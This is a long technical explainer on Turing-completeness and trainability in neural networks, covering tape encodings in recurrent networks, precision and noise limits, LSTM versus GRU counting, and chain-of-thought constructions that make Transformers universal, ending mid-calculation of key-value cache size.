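# Turing-completeness and trainability in neural networks

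## What do "Turing-complete" and "trainable" mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers rarely choose the weights by hand. Instead, a training algorithm starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A computer program is a finite list of exact instructions that works on inputs of any length. Since the early 1990s, theorists have proved that several kinds of neural network can, in principle, carry out any computer program. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training would find them or whether the resulting network would be practical to run. Researchers would like a single design that can compute whatever a general-purpose computer can and that keeps the ease of training that made neural networks useful. Much of the disagreement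 about whether they already have one comes from loose use of the terms "Turing-complete" and "trainable".

Recurrent networks and Transformers come up often. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a running summary, called its state, at each step. A Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, looks back over a stretch of text, called its context window, each time it produces the next token (a word or a piece of one).

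### Turing machines and universality

In 1936 Alan Turing described an abstract machine that imitates a person calculating with pencil and paper. It has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol or a blank. A head sits over one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a finite table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The tape never runs out, but only finitely many cells are non-blank at any moment.

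Here is a complete Turing machine. It flips every bit of a string and stops at the first blank.

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | A |
| A | 1 | 0 | right | A |
| A | blank | blank | stay | halt |

If the machine starts at the left end of 011, it reads 0, writes 1 and moves right. It then reads 1, writes 0 and moves right, and does the same for the second 1. When it reaches the blank, it halts with 100 on the tape. The rules don't depend on the string's length, so the same three rules can process a million bits in a million and one steps.

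A Turing machine may run forever on some inputs, so the function it computes may have no value there. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026), a conference paper on the computing power of Transformers, gives the usual definition, which allows for this. A function is Turing-computable if some Turing machine halts with the right output wherever the function has a value, and runs forever everywhere else. A class of objects is Turing-complete, or universal, if for every such function the class contains an object that computes it. Each of these objects must accept inputs of any length, so a network that accepts at most a thousand symbols does not qualify, however well it performs within that limit.

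The definition of Turing-completeness applies to a class of machines. The class of all Turing machines is Turing-complete, even though one member, the bit-flipper, can only flip bits. With neural networks, the architecture defines the class, and each setting of the weights gives one member. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes software that takes a machine's rule table and sets every weight of a network that carries out the machine's steps, without training. A different machine needs a different network. The part of the network that stores the table needs one hidden neuron for each pair of state and symbol, so the bit-flipper would need three.

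A single fixed machine can also be universal. Turing showed how to build a machine that reads a description of any other machine from its tape, along with that machine's input, and then does what that machine would have done. The neural equivalent is a network with frozen weights that interprets programs, so the user can make it do something new by changing only the input. *Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes networks that would replace the whole computer, lists "universally programmable" as a separate requirement from "Turing complete". *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports training a small network that interprets programs. A Turing-complete class of networks always contains such interpreters, because interpreting programs is a computable task, but training may produce a network that isn't one.

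### Why the memory has to come from somewhere

Suppose a recurrent network's state consists of d numbers, each stored in p bits, where p is the network's precision. Each number can take at most 2^p values, so the whole state can take at most 2^(pd). *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) uses this count to turn a finite-precision network into a finite-state machine. One of the paper's networks has 12 numbers in its state, which at 32 bits each allows 2^384 states, or about 4 × 10^115.

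The number of states is still finite, so the network can't do some very simple tasks. One is accepting only strings that consist of some a's followed by the same number of b's. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021), a primer on the theory, uses this as the standard example of a task that needs unbounded memory, because the machine has to remember how many a's it has read. A counting argument shows why the network fails. It has at most 2^(pd) states, so if it reads runs of a's of every length from 1 to 2^(pd) + 1, two runs of different lengths, i and j, must leave it in the same state. If each of those runs is followed by i b's, the network gives the same answer for both strings, even though only the first is balanced. It therefore gets one of them wrong, however it is trained.

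The tasks that remain possible under this argument are the regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. A finite automaton is a machine with states and rules but no tape to write on. Regular expressions, the search patterns familiar to programmers, describe the same sets. A machine with finite memory can still handle long inputs. *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (Akhlaghpour, 2020) gives the example of finding the remainder when a number of any length is divided by 7, which needs only a handful of states. The bit-flipper also needs very little memory, because it never goes back to a cell it has written. However, no finite automaton can check whether brackets balance.

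To be universal, a fixed-size network therefore needs unbounded memory, which it can get in one of three ways. It can store a whole string in a single number with no limit on its digits, which is called a tape encoding. It can write tokens into its own context and read them back, using the text as memory. Or it can act as a controller that reads from and writes to a separate store. It also needs unlimited running time. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, notes that neural networks usually have bounded depth or bounded memory, and that either one rules out universality. A stack of forty layers, used once, performs the same number of consecutive steps however hard the input is. A universal network has to apply the same layers repeatedly until the computation finishes.

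### "But all computers are finite"

One objection is that this standard seems unfair to neural networks, because no physical object meets it. A laptop has a fixed amount of memory, so by the counting argument it is also a finite automaton, yet people still call it a general-purpose computer.

Akhlaghpour answers that "unbounded" means unbounded by the machine's description. A Turing machine's rule table sets no limit on the tape; any limit comes separately, from physics and budgets. The article *On recursion* gives the example of a machine that computes the digits of π. If the tape has room for only two digits, the machine writes two, but its rules already determine the third, and it would write that digit if it had more tape. Akhlaghpour adds that the same objection would also rule out finite automata, which are idealised too because their definition sets no limit on input length or running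 time. Limiting the input reduces a finite automaton to a lookup table, so the objection would imply that lookup tables are the right theory of laptops, which nobody accepts.

To test whether memory is a system's only limit, we can add memory, change nothing else, and check whether the same program handles longer inputs. A sorting program passes. A recurrent network with a fixed-size state and fixed precision fails because it has nowhere to put the extra memory. Enlarging its state would add weights, which someone would then have to set or train.

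It is harder to say whether Transformers are Turing-complete. In the blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023), Akhlaghpour first claimed that a finite-state machine could simulate any Transformer, but later withdrew the claim after learning that the architecture itself doesn't limit how many tokens it can process. Cui and colleagues instead treat a deployed model's context window as part of the model, so a longer window makes a different model. Precision raises the same question of whether a limit is part of the model. In the blog post, Akhlaghpour treats switching to more digits as no different from buying more memory, so long as the number of digits stays finite. But in the 2020 paper, which concerns physical and biological systems, Akhlaghpour wrote that digits realistically hold less than a few dozen bits. Both positions seem right for their own subjects, since digits can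 be added at will in software but not to a voltage.

### Two more classes of problem

Theorists also classify problems by the time and parallelism they need, and two of these classes recur in work on Transformers. P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the input length n (such as n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). Theorists usually use P as the formal approximation of the problems that are feasible to solve.

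TC0 is a class of problems defined using Boolean circuits, which are fixed wirings of logic gates. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each length. TC0 contains the problems that such families can solve when the depth stays constant, the number of gates grows polynomially with input length, and the gates include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Standard Transformers that answer without writing intermediate tokens can solve only problems in TC0. TC0 lies inside P. Because majority gates can count, it includes the task of matching a's with b's, which no finite automaton can do, but some regular languages probably lie outside it. A small recurrent network and a large Transformer can therefore fail on different problems.

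### What training needs

A neural network that can represent a program cannot necessarily learn it. Cui and colleagues warn that Turing-completeness does not establish whether a model can "acquire, generalize, or robustly use the relevant solution". Wei, Chen and Ma, in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, had already objected to constructions that rely on infinite precision, and proposed a stricter definition that requires the network in such a proof to also be learnable from data.

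Almost all training today uses gradient descent. A loss function L scores how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient ∇L is the list of L's derivatives with respect to each weight, and it says which way, and how strongly, a small change in each weight would move the loss. Training repeats one update many times:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and η is a small step size. The method uses only information about the loss very close to the current weights, so it works when small changes in the weights produce small, informative changes in the loss.

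Over a long computation the gradient has to travel. Write the network's state at step t as hₜ, computed from hₜ₋₁ and the current input. If an error shows up only at the last step T, the chain rule of calculus gives its dependence on the state at an earlier step k as a product:

∂L/∂hₖ = ∂L/∂h_T · J_T · J_(T−1) · … · J_(k+1)

Each J is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives showing how a small change in one state alters the next. Backpropagation through time multiplies these matrices backwards through the run. When an error appears a thousand steps after a computation, the correction to that computation passes through a thousand matrices.

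Discrete choices cause a different problem, because they provide no gradient that training can use to improve the weights. Suppose a network moves a tape head right whenever a score exceeds zero, and the score is currently 0.30. If a slight change to a weight raises the score to 0.31, the head still moves right and the loss doesn't change. The derivative is therefore zero, even if moving right was a serious mistake. At the threshold, the move flips and the loss jumps, so the derivative doesn't exist there.

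Teacher forcing gives each action its own immediate correction. During training, the network receives the recorded correct history at each step instead of the history it would have produced itself. For example, a network learning to imitate the bit-flipper on 011 might write the wrong symbol in the first cell and try to move left. The next training step still shows it the second cell, as though it had acted correctly, and the loss compares its second action with the right one. However, the network isn't trained to recover from its own errors, which it may have to do once it runs alone. Papazov and colleagues also tested their 2026 interpreter under teacher forcing, and counted a run as correct only if every action matched the expert's. The forcing should be harmless under such a strict score, because a deterministic controller that never errs would have produced the same history unaided.

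"Trainable" can accordingly mean several things, and a design may have one without the others. Three tests separate them:

- **Cost per step.** How much arithmetic and memory does one more step of computation take, and does the amount grow as the run gets longer?
- **A useful gradient.** Does the derivative of the loss reach the decisions that caused an error, and does it point towards something better?
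- **Length generalization.** Does the trained network stay correct on inputs longer than any in its training set?

The last of these depends heavily on how the test inputs are chosen. In their 2025 paper on arithmetic, Papazov and colleagues define a "probabilistic" score, the greatest number of digits at which a model makes no error on ten random pairs of numbers, and a "robust" score, which also requires no errors on numbers made of one repeated digit. The Neural GPU, a 2015 design, shows the gap between them. After training to multiply binary numbers of up to 20 digits, its best versions handled random numbers of 2,000 digits, yet every trained version failed on some highly regular inputs only a few digits long. Such a network has learned a function that usually, but not always, gives the same result as multiplication. Even passing every case in a finite test does not prove that a network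 has learned the rule, since no general procedure can decide whether two Turing machines always agree.

### The charge against universal networks

In the same November 2025 paper, the three EPFL researchers write that, to the best of their knowledge, every earlier universal family of models commits at least one of two "unforgivable sins for optimization".

The paper calls one category "Exploding Computation Time". It includes recurrent networks with unlimited precision, Transformers whose context keeps growing, and recurrent models with an expanding memory that gradients can pass through. In all of these, a longer computation makes the network slower to run and lengthens the path between an output and the gradient signal that should correct it. The other category, "Uninformative Gradients", covers models that decide when to stop by a non-differentiable rule and models that act on an outside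 environment that returns no derivative. Many well-known designs are in neither category only because the paper does not regard them as Turing-complete.

The EPFL group's conclusion that the earlier work makes gradient-based training "impossible" is too strong. Large language models are Transformers, and companies train them by gradient descent on contexts many thousands of tokens long. Training gets harder by degrees as the context grows. Whether gradients are a problem depends on the training data as much as on the architecture. Where a record of correct actions exists, teacher forcing can correct each action directly, and no derivative has to pass through the environment. The EPFL group also relies on this, since its controller picks discrete moves on an outside grid too.

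In the 2026 paper, Papazov and colleagues no longer speak of sins, but they still argue that earlier proofs rest on assumptions that "preclude effective optimization". They also concede that universality at finite precision is not new, and they now base their claim to novelty on what their controller learned from demonstrations and on proofs about the rules they extracted from it. Universal networks exist both with and without finite precision, so the remaining question is how each one fares on computation, gradients and length.

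## How can a recurrent network with unlimited precision run any program?

A tape encoding gives a fixed-size network unbounded memory by keeping the whole tape in the digits of one or two numbers. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, worked out the version that later constructions build on. Their neurons are very simple. At each step, every neuron takes a weighted sum of the neurons' previous values, adds a constant and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

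σ(x) = min(1, max(0, x))

All the weights are fractions, so all the values stay fractions too. The function σ leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, which lets a neuron hold a fraction with any number of digits. This is essential because if neurons could output only 0 or 1, a network of N neurons would have at most 2^N states and would be a finite automaton.

### Two stacks make a tape

A stack is a pile of symbols in which a program can only read the top symbol, remove it (pop) or put a new one above it (push). Cutting a tape at the head gives two stacks. The cells to the left of the head form one, with the nearest cell on top. The cell under the head and everything to its right form the other. When the machine writes a symbol and moves right, the network pops the old symbol off the right stack and pushes the new one onto the left stack. When the machine moves left instead, the network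 replaces the top symbol of the right stack with the new one, then moves the top symbol of the left stack onto the right stack. An empty stack represents the endless blank cells on that side of the tape.

Each stack of bits becomes one number q, written in base 4. Bit 0 becomes the digit 1, bit 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top of the stack comes first after the point. The empty stack is 0. Every operation is then a line of simple arithmetic:

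- Push bit b: q′ = q/4 + (2b + 1)/4
- Pop bit b: q′ = 4q − (2b + 1)
- Read the top bit: σ(4q − 2)
- Test for emptiness: σ(4q), which gives 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other

Dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right and makes room for a new one. Multiplying by 4 moves them back.

Take the bit-flipping machine again, started at the left end of 011. The right stack holds all three symbols, so its base-4 digits are 1, 3, 3 and its value is 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 0.484375. To read the top, the network computes 4 × 0.484375 − 2 = −0.0625, which σ clips to 0. The rule for 0 is to write 1 and move right. The pop gives 4 × 0.484375 − 1 = 0.9375, and the push onto the empty left stack gives 0/4 + 3/4 = 0.75. The whole run looks like this:

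| Machine steps done | Right stack (digits) | 4q − 2 | Symbol read | Left stack (digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484375 (133) | −0.0625 | 0 | 0 (empty) |
| 1 | 0.9375 (33) | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 (3) |
| 2 | 0.75 (3) | 1 | 1 | 0.4375 (13) |
| 3 | 0 (empty) | – | blank | 0.359375 (113) |

At the end, the left stack's digits are 1, 1, 3, which stand for 0, 0, 1 from the top down. The top is the cell nearest the head, so the tape correctly reads 100 from left to right.

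### Why the code leaves gaps

The stack is encoded in base 4, using only two of the four digits, because ordinary binary would fail. In binary, a stack with a single 1 has the value 0.5, and a stack with a 0 on top of twenty 1s is less than a millionth below that. To read the top bit, the network would need a function that climbs from 0 to 1 within this gap, which halves with each additional 1. No fixed weight could make the function steep enough for every stack. Binary would also give a stack of 0s the same value as an empty one.

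With the digits 1 and 3, every stack with 0 on top is encoded as a number between 1/4 and 1/2, and every stack with 1 on top as a number between 3/4 and 1. No valid stack falls between 1/2 and 3/4, so a function with a slope of 4 can rise from 0 to 1 across the gap, however long the stack grows. In the course slides *Turing Machines and RNNs*, Yang calls this gap a "margin" and gets the same effect in base 3 by giving each symbol of the alphabet its own number.

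### Choosing an operation without multiplying

The network also has to carry out the rule table. A group of neurons records the machine's current state, and together with the tops of the two stacks it determines what should happen next. The obvious way to select an operation is to multiply each candidate result by a signal that is 1 for the right candidate and 0 for the others. Jordan Pollack had built a universal network with such multiplications in the 1980s, and conjectured that they were necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that clipping can do the same job. To pop a stack when a control signal c is 1, and leave it alone when c is 0, the network computes:

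q′ = σ( σ(4q − 2b + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c) )

When c = 1, the first inner term equals 4q − (2b + 1), which encodes the popped stack, and the second is negative, so σ sets it to 0. When c = 0, the first term is negative, so σ sets it to 0, and the second equals q, so the stack is unchanged.

The network takes four steps to simulate one step of the machine. It reads the stacks, matches the readings against the current state, computes the new state and the candidate stacks, and adds the candidates, all but one of which are 0. Simulating a machine that runs for T steps therefore takes 4T network steps, plus time proportional to the input's length to load the input. An earlier construction, in Siegelmann and Sontag's *Turing computability with neural nets* (1991), used a unary code, a kind of tally, and was exponentially slower.

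The restriction to fractions matters because a weight that can be any real number can hold infinitely many digits. Yang explains that one could list all the strings of a language in order of length, write the list into the digits of a single weight, and have the network compare its input with each entry in turn. Such a network can decide any language, including those that no Turing machine can decide, but it tells us little about computation because its weight already stores an infinite list of answers. With fractions, every number has finitely many digits at every moment, but there is no limit on how many.

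### From 1,058 neurons to 40

Siegelmann and Sontag estimated that 1,058 neurons suffice for a single network that can interpret any program. They called the estimate "very conservative". In 2021, Chung and Siegelmann, in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a formula for the number of neurons that any given machine needs:

n = 2|Γ| + ⌈log₂|Q|⌉ + |Q||Γ| + 5

Here |Γ| is the number of tape symbols, |Q| is the number of states, and |Q||Γ| is the number of neurons that store the rule table. Their network takes three steps per machine step instead of four. It finds the rule that applies, computes the new state and the shifted stacks in temporary neurons, and copies the stacks back. They applied the formula to a universal machine with 6 states and 4 symbols, which gives a universal network of 8 + 3 + 24 + 5 = 40 neurons.

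This universal network needs O(T⁶) time to simulate a machine that runs for T steps. It is slow because it does so by simulating a Turing machine that Neary and Woods designed to be small (*Four Small Universal Turing Machines*, 2009). That small machine simulates a bi-tag system, which in turn simulates the original machine. A bi-tag system repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a word and appends others at the back. The bi-tag system here takes on the order of T³ steps, and the small machine roughly squares that. For a program of 1,000 steps, the universal network's running time is on the order of 10¹⁸, while a network built for that one program finishes in 3,000 steps.

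Chung and Siegelmann describe their 40-neuron network as the smallest to date, which is doubtful because Siegelmann and Margenstern had already listed a universal network of 25 neurons, published by Piotr Indyk in 1995, in *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality* (1999). Siegelmann and Margenstern then reduced the number to nine by allowing some multiplication. The record matters little for practice, because the number of neurons reflects the size of the rule table and the memory is stored in the digits. A nine-neuron network still needs unlimited digits, as does one with 1,058 neurons.

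### The price in digits

Each base-4 symbol takes two bits, so a tape of n symbols needs about 2n bits of precision. A Turing machine changes one cell per step, however long its tape is, but the network shifts the whole tape at every push and pop, so each operation gets slower as the tape fills. A program that runs for T steps can fill about T cells, so simulating it can take on the order of T² single-bit operations. This is a simple case of exploding computation time, the EPFL group's first objection.

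Ordinary hardware stores only a limited number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough for 12 symbols, and a 64-bit number has 53, enough for 26. (*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) puts the 32-bit limit at roughly 15, which seems slightly generous.) When the network pushes a thirteenth symbol into a 32-bit number, the bottom of the stack is rounded away, but the top still reads correctly. The mistake shows up only when the head returns to the damaged cells, and by then each pop has multiplied the rounding error by 4, which is also pop's derivative. Such a network could pass a long series of tests and fail on the first input that sends it back across the tape.

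Jonathan Bates ran into the same limit in working code. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, whose software the previous section described, includes two versions of the Siegelmann–Sontag network. One uses four layers per machine step and base 4. The other uses a single layer per step, which requires wider gaps and therefore base 40, where each symbol takes about 5.3 bits. Because 40 is not a power of two, a binary computer also has to round from the first push. Bates calculates that with 64-bit numbers this version can pop reliably nine times, enough to check bracket strings of length 8.

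### What is left after rounding

A network with fixed precision can do no more than a finite automaton, by the counting argument in the previous section. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) shows conversely that any finite automaton with |Q| states and |Σ| input symbols can be implemented as a simple recurrent network of |Q||Σ| neurons with exact, finite-precision values. Fixed-precision simple recurrent networks and finite automata are therefore equally powerful in the strict mathematical sense.

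In practice, some networks with finite precision can do much more than others, because a counter needs far less precision than a tape. Counting up to n takes only about log₂ n bits. A 32-bit float can count in ones to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but can hold a tape of only 12 symbols. Whether an architecture can count therefore matters, and Weiss and colleagues compared this ability in two popular recurrent designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), from 2014. Both use gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state to keep, and practitioners often treat the two as interchangeable.

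The difference lies in one line of each design. An LSTM updates its memory cell by

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · c̃ₜ

where f and i are separate gates and c̃ is a proposed change between −1 and 1. With both gates fully open and c̃ at 1 or −1, the cell goes up or down by one, without limit. A GRU uses a single gate z for both purposes:

hₜ = zₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) · h̃ₜ

Each value in a GRU's new state is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. The GRU must therefore represent all its counts within that range, which requires precisely balanced gate values.

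Weiss and colleagues then trained small LSTM and GRU networks to accept n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was right up to n = 256. Beyond that it began to accept strings with one b too many, because its gates had not opened completely and it might, for example, count up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. The GRU made the same mistake from n = 39, well within its training range. On random strings built from numbers up to about 200, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%. A plot of the LSTM's state showed the value of one cell rising and falling like a counter. Gradient descent can evidently find a counter, though a slightly inaccurate one. Weiss and colleagues thought it unlikely to find "carefully orchestrated mathematical constructions" such as the tape encoding, but they did not test this.

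A machine with two counters is universal if its running time is unlimited. But a counter machine that takes one step per input symbol cannot even recognise palindromes, so counters cannot replace a tape at that speed.

### Noise is worse than rounding

A programmer who runs out of digits can add more, but this doesn't work for an analog device, in which noise slightly disturbs every value at every step. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (full version 1998), Maass and Orponen proved that a network with such noise can recognise only regular languages if its values stay within a bounded region, the noise has a reasonably smooth distribution, and the network must be right with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. This holds however small the noise is and however long the network runs, even if its weights are arbitrary real numbers.

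Even small noise limits how many symbols the base-4 code can reliably store. The sixth symbol in a stack changes q by 2/4⁶, about 0.0005, so noise of 0.001 obscures it. Making the noise a thousand times smaller lets the stack reliably hold only about five more symbols. At any given noise level, only finitely many values of the state can be reliably distinguished, so the network is again a finite automaton.

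Maass and Orponen also showed that this bound is tight in one respect. For every regular language, there is a recurrent network that recognises it perfectly, provided that the noise never exceeds some small fixed size. Siegelmann and Margenstern note that noise without such a limit, such as Gaussian noise, can reduce a network further, to recognising only "definite" languages, where only the last few symbols of a string count. The tape encoding is therefore a poor model of a brain or an analog chip, but it remains sound in digital software that can supply as many digits as the computation needs. Chung and Siegelmann also offer an alternative that keeps precision fixed and stores the overflow from the tape in a growing stack of extra neurons.

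### Building a network and finding one

The designers of the universal networks in this section worked out every weight by hand or by formula, rather than having the networks learn them. Carmantini, beim Graben and colleagues (2015), in *Turing Computation with Recurrent Artificial Neural Networks*, gave a general procedure for programming recurrent networks from descriptions of Turing machines, and Bates's software does this automatically. For the recurrent version, the software fits some weights by least squares, a standard method for solving linear equations as closely as possible. But it fits them to the complete list of the machine's possible situations and the correct response to each, so someone has to know the program already.

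Compiled weights would be a good starting point for testing whether gradient descent preserves or breaks a correct machine. Bates reports no such training, but the networks are ordinary PyTorch modules, so anyone could try it. Bates lists as open questions how much disturbance the weights can tolerate and whether further training would replace the general method with shortcuts.

Evidence from simpler hand-built networks suggests that training would do some harm. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) found that for one simple formal language the correct network is not an optimum of the usual training objectives, even with common safeguards against overfitting such as penalties on large weights. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started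 training from perfect networks for several languages. Gradient descent drifted away from the perfect weights, and predictions on test strings got worse. A finite training set has accidental patterns, such as a few too many short strings, and a network can lower its loss by matching them.

How much worse the result gets depends on what the search can change. Abudy and colleagues also ran a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks at random and keeps the better ones. When it could change only the weights of a network for balanced brackets, with no penalty on complexity, the test loss ended 1.3% above the best possible value. When it could also add neurons and connections, the loss ended 15.1% above. Their gradient descent runs covered only languages that need counting, because the hand-built networks for the harder ones contained functions without usable derivatives. These results therefore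 don't directly test a compiled Turing machine.

One objective did keep the correct networks nearly intact. It adds to the usual loss the number of bits needed to write the network down, so a weight of 1/10 adds less to the loss than a weight of 0.02234. With this objective, the balanced-bracket network stayed within 0.1% of the optimum in both searches. The number of bits changes in jumps and has no useful derivative, so Abudy and colleagues had to use a genetic algorithm to minimise it.

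## How does a growing context make a Transformer universal, and what does it cost?

A recurrent network has to store an unlimited tape in the digits of its numbers, but a Transformer can write its memory out as text and read it back. The tokens it writes before its answer are called its chain of thought. If that chain can grow without limit, it can serve as the tape.

Transformers read their context through attention. For each token in the window, the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. For the newest token, it also computes a query. It multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each token. It then takes a weighted average of the values, giving more weight to tokens with higher scores. Ordinary Transformers turn scores into weights with the softmax function, which gives every token some weight. Most universality proofs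 use hardmax, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token or splits it equally among tokens that tie. Each set of these computations is called an attention head. A layer runs several heads in parallel and passes their results to a small feed-forward network.

### Reading the tape from a log

A Transformer can only add tokens, so it can't overwrite tape cells as a Turing machine does. In *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) got around this by having the network produce one record for each step of the machine and use the earlier records to work out what the tape now holds. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) adapted the idea to the decoder-only design of today's language models, in which a single stack of layers handles both input and output.

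In their version, each record gives the state the machine entered, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The bit-flipping machine never returns to a cell, so suppose we change it to turn around at the first blank and walk back. On the input 011, its run begins like this:

| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | right |
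| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | right |
| 4 | 4 | blank | blank | left |
| 5 | ? | ? | | |

To produce the fifth record, the network first computes the head's position by adding up the recorded moves, three to the right and one to the left, which puts the head on cell 3. It then looks for the latest record made on cell 3. This is the record of step 3, which wrote a 0, so the head is now reading a 0. If no such record existed, the cell would still hold its input symbol, or a blank if it lay beyond the input. The feed-forward network, which contains the rule table, combines the symbol under the head with the current state and gives the next record, so each machine step takes one token.

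The hard part is matching cell numbers. An attention head computes averages, so it gets the sum of the moves divided by the number of tokens so far, and this divisor differs from token to token. Merrill and Sabharwal remove it with layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed length. A token at cell x forms the list (x, 1, −x, −1). If the first two entries are both divided by the same number, rescaling cancels the division. The score between a query for cell q and a key for cell k is then

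(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This equals 1 when q = k and is smaller otherwise. It is 0.99 for cells 3 and 2, but only 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1 for cells 1,000 and 999. Near cell 10,000, the gap for neighbouring cells is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so small that 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the value to 1. The precision therefore has to grow with the length of the run, although only logarithmically. With gaps this small, softmax would give neighbouring cells almost the same weight and blend their symbols, so the proof needs hardmax.

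Merrill and Sabharwal make two smaller changes to the usual design. The network can normalize a chosen part of its internal values instead of all of them, and a token can't attend to itself. Without the second change, a token's search for the last visit to its cell would return the token itself.

### What has to grow

The input length n, the number of machine steps t, and the number of tape cells used, s, determine the resources a simulation needs.

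The network of Pérez and colleagues is small, with one encoder layer and three decoder layers. Each token's vector has 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries, where |Q| is the number of states and |Σ| the number of symbols. For the original bit-flipper, counting its halting state, that makes 27. But the window must hold the input and the whole log, n + t tokens, and the proof allows numbers of unlimited precision. Pérez and colleagues explain why fixed precision isn't enough. Without information about positions, their Transformer responds only to the proportions of the symbols in its input, so it can't tell whether a string has an even number of a's. Adding position numbers doesn't remove this limitation at fixed precision, because they can then take only finitely many values, which amounts to using a larger alphabet. The 2021 journal version of the proof uses a number of bits that grows only as log t.

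Bhattamishra and colleagues gave an indirect proof of universality in 2020, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026). They showed that a Transformer can simulate a recurrent network, then relied on Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem. This proof again requires the unlimited digits of the tape encoding, in addition to the growing window.

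Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs a window of n + t and a number of bits that grows as log(n + t). They also showed that a Transformer gains little over one that answers at once if the number of tokens it writes grows only as log n. It can recognise every regular language if that number is proportional to n. If the number can be any polynomial in n, the solvable problems are exactly those in P. The length of the chain of thought therefore acts much like running time on an ordinary computer.

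Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, replaced hardmax with the softmax that real models use. Their Transformer simulates a counter machine, so it doesn't need to search for a single record. Each token names a rule that the machine has just applied, and the value of a counter follows from how often each rule appears in the text. Computing that value requires only an average over all tokens, which softmax can easily produce.

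For example, their machine for recognizing an even number of a's has a main rule that subtracts 2 from the count while the count is above zero, and another rule that accepts when the count is exactly zero. On a string with four a's, the network writes the subtracting rule twice and then accepts. On a string with three, it writes the rule twice, reaches −1, where no rule applies, and rejects.

Counts lose most information about order, and Jiang and colleagues prove that this version can't recognise palindromes. To fix this, they add a positional rule, the same for every machine, that determines which earlier tokens a given token may count. The network writes dummy tokens until the binary form of its current position encodes the input. This completes the proof of universality but is very slow. An input of 20 letters requires a position of at least 2²¹, so the network writes at least two million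 tokens before the simulation starts. The counter machine adds a further slowdown because it has to store the tape as a number and change it by small steps. Jiang and colleagues leave bounds on the running time to future work. The weights have fixed precision, but the averages computed from them need more digits as the text grows, and Cui and colleagues class the required precision as unbounded.

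Li and Wang (2025) show in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that a Transformer with fixed numerical precision can be universal if its context window works as a queue, in which the oldest token drops out whenever a new one comes in. They simulate a Post machine, an automaton that removes symbols from the front of a queue and adds symbols at the back. The queue holds the tape as a loop, with one tape symbol and the machine's state in each token, and a single attention head in a single layer fetches the oldest token. The window needs to hold only about s tokens, where s is the length of the tape. With a window of length s, such Transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in space proportional to s.

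The queue makes the simulation slow because it moves in only one direction. Bringing the previous cell to the front can require cycling through the whole tape once, so one machine step can take on the order of s tokens. Up to constant factors, the four direct constructions compare as follows.

| Construction | Tokens for t steps | Window | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | t | n + t | unlimited |
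| Merrill and Sabharwal | t | n + t | log(n + t) bits |
| Jiang and colleagues | no bound given | whole record | unlimited |
| Li and Wang | t × s | s | fixed |

### The bill for a million steps

If a Transformer simulates a machine for a million steps and logs each step in one token, each attention head compares its query with about one key to write the first record and a million to write the last. The total is 1 + 2 + … + 1,000,000, or about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons per head. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the total. Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound on the time needed to simulate a Transformer has the same quadratic growth, because each pass loops over all the earlier keys and values.

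The network also needs somewhere to put those keys and values. Recomputing them for every new token would be wasteful, so software stores them in a cache. Consider a model with 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of width 128, and 2 bytes per number. Each token takes up

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

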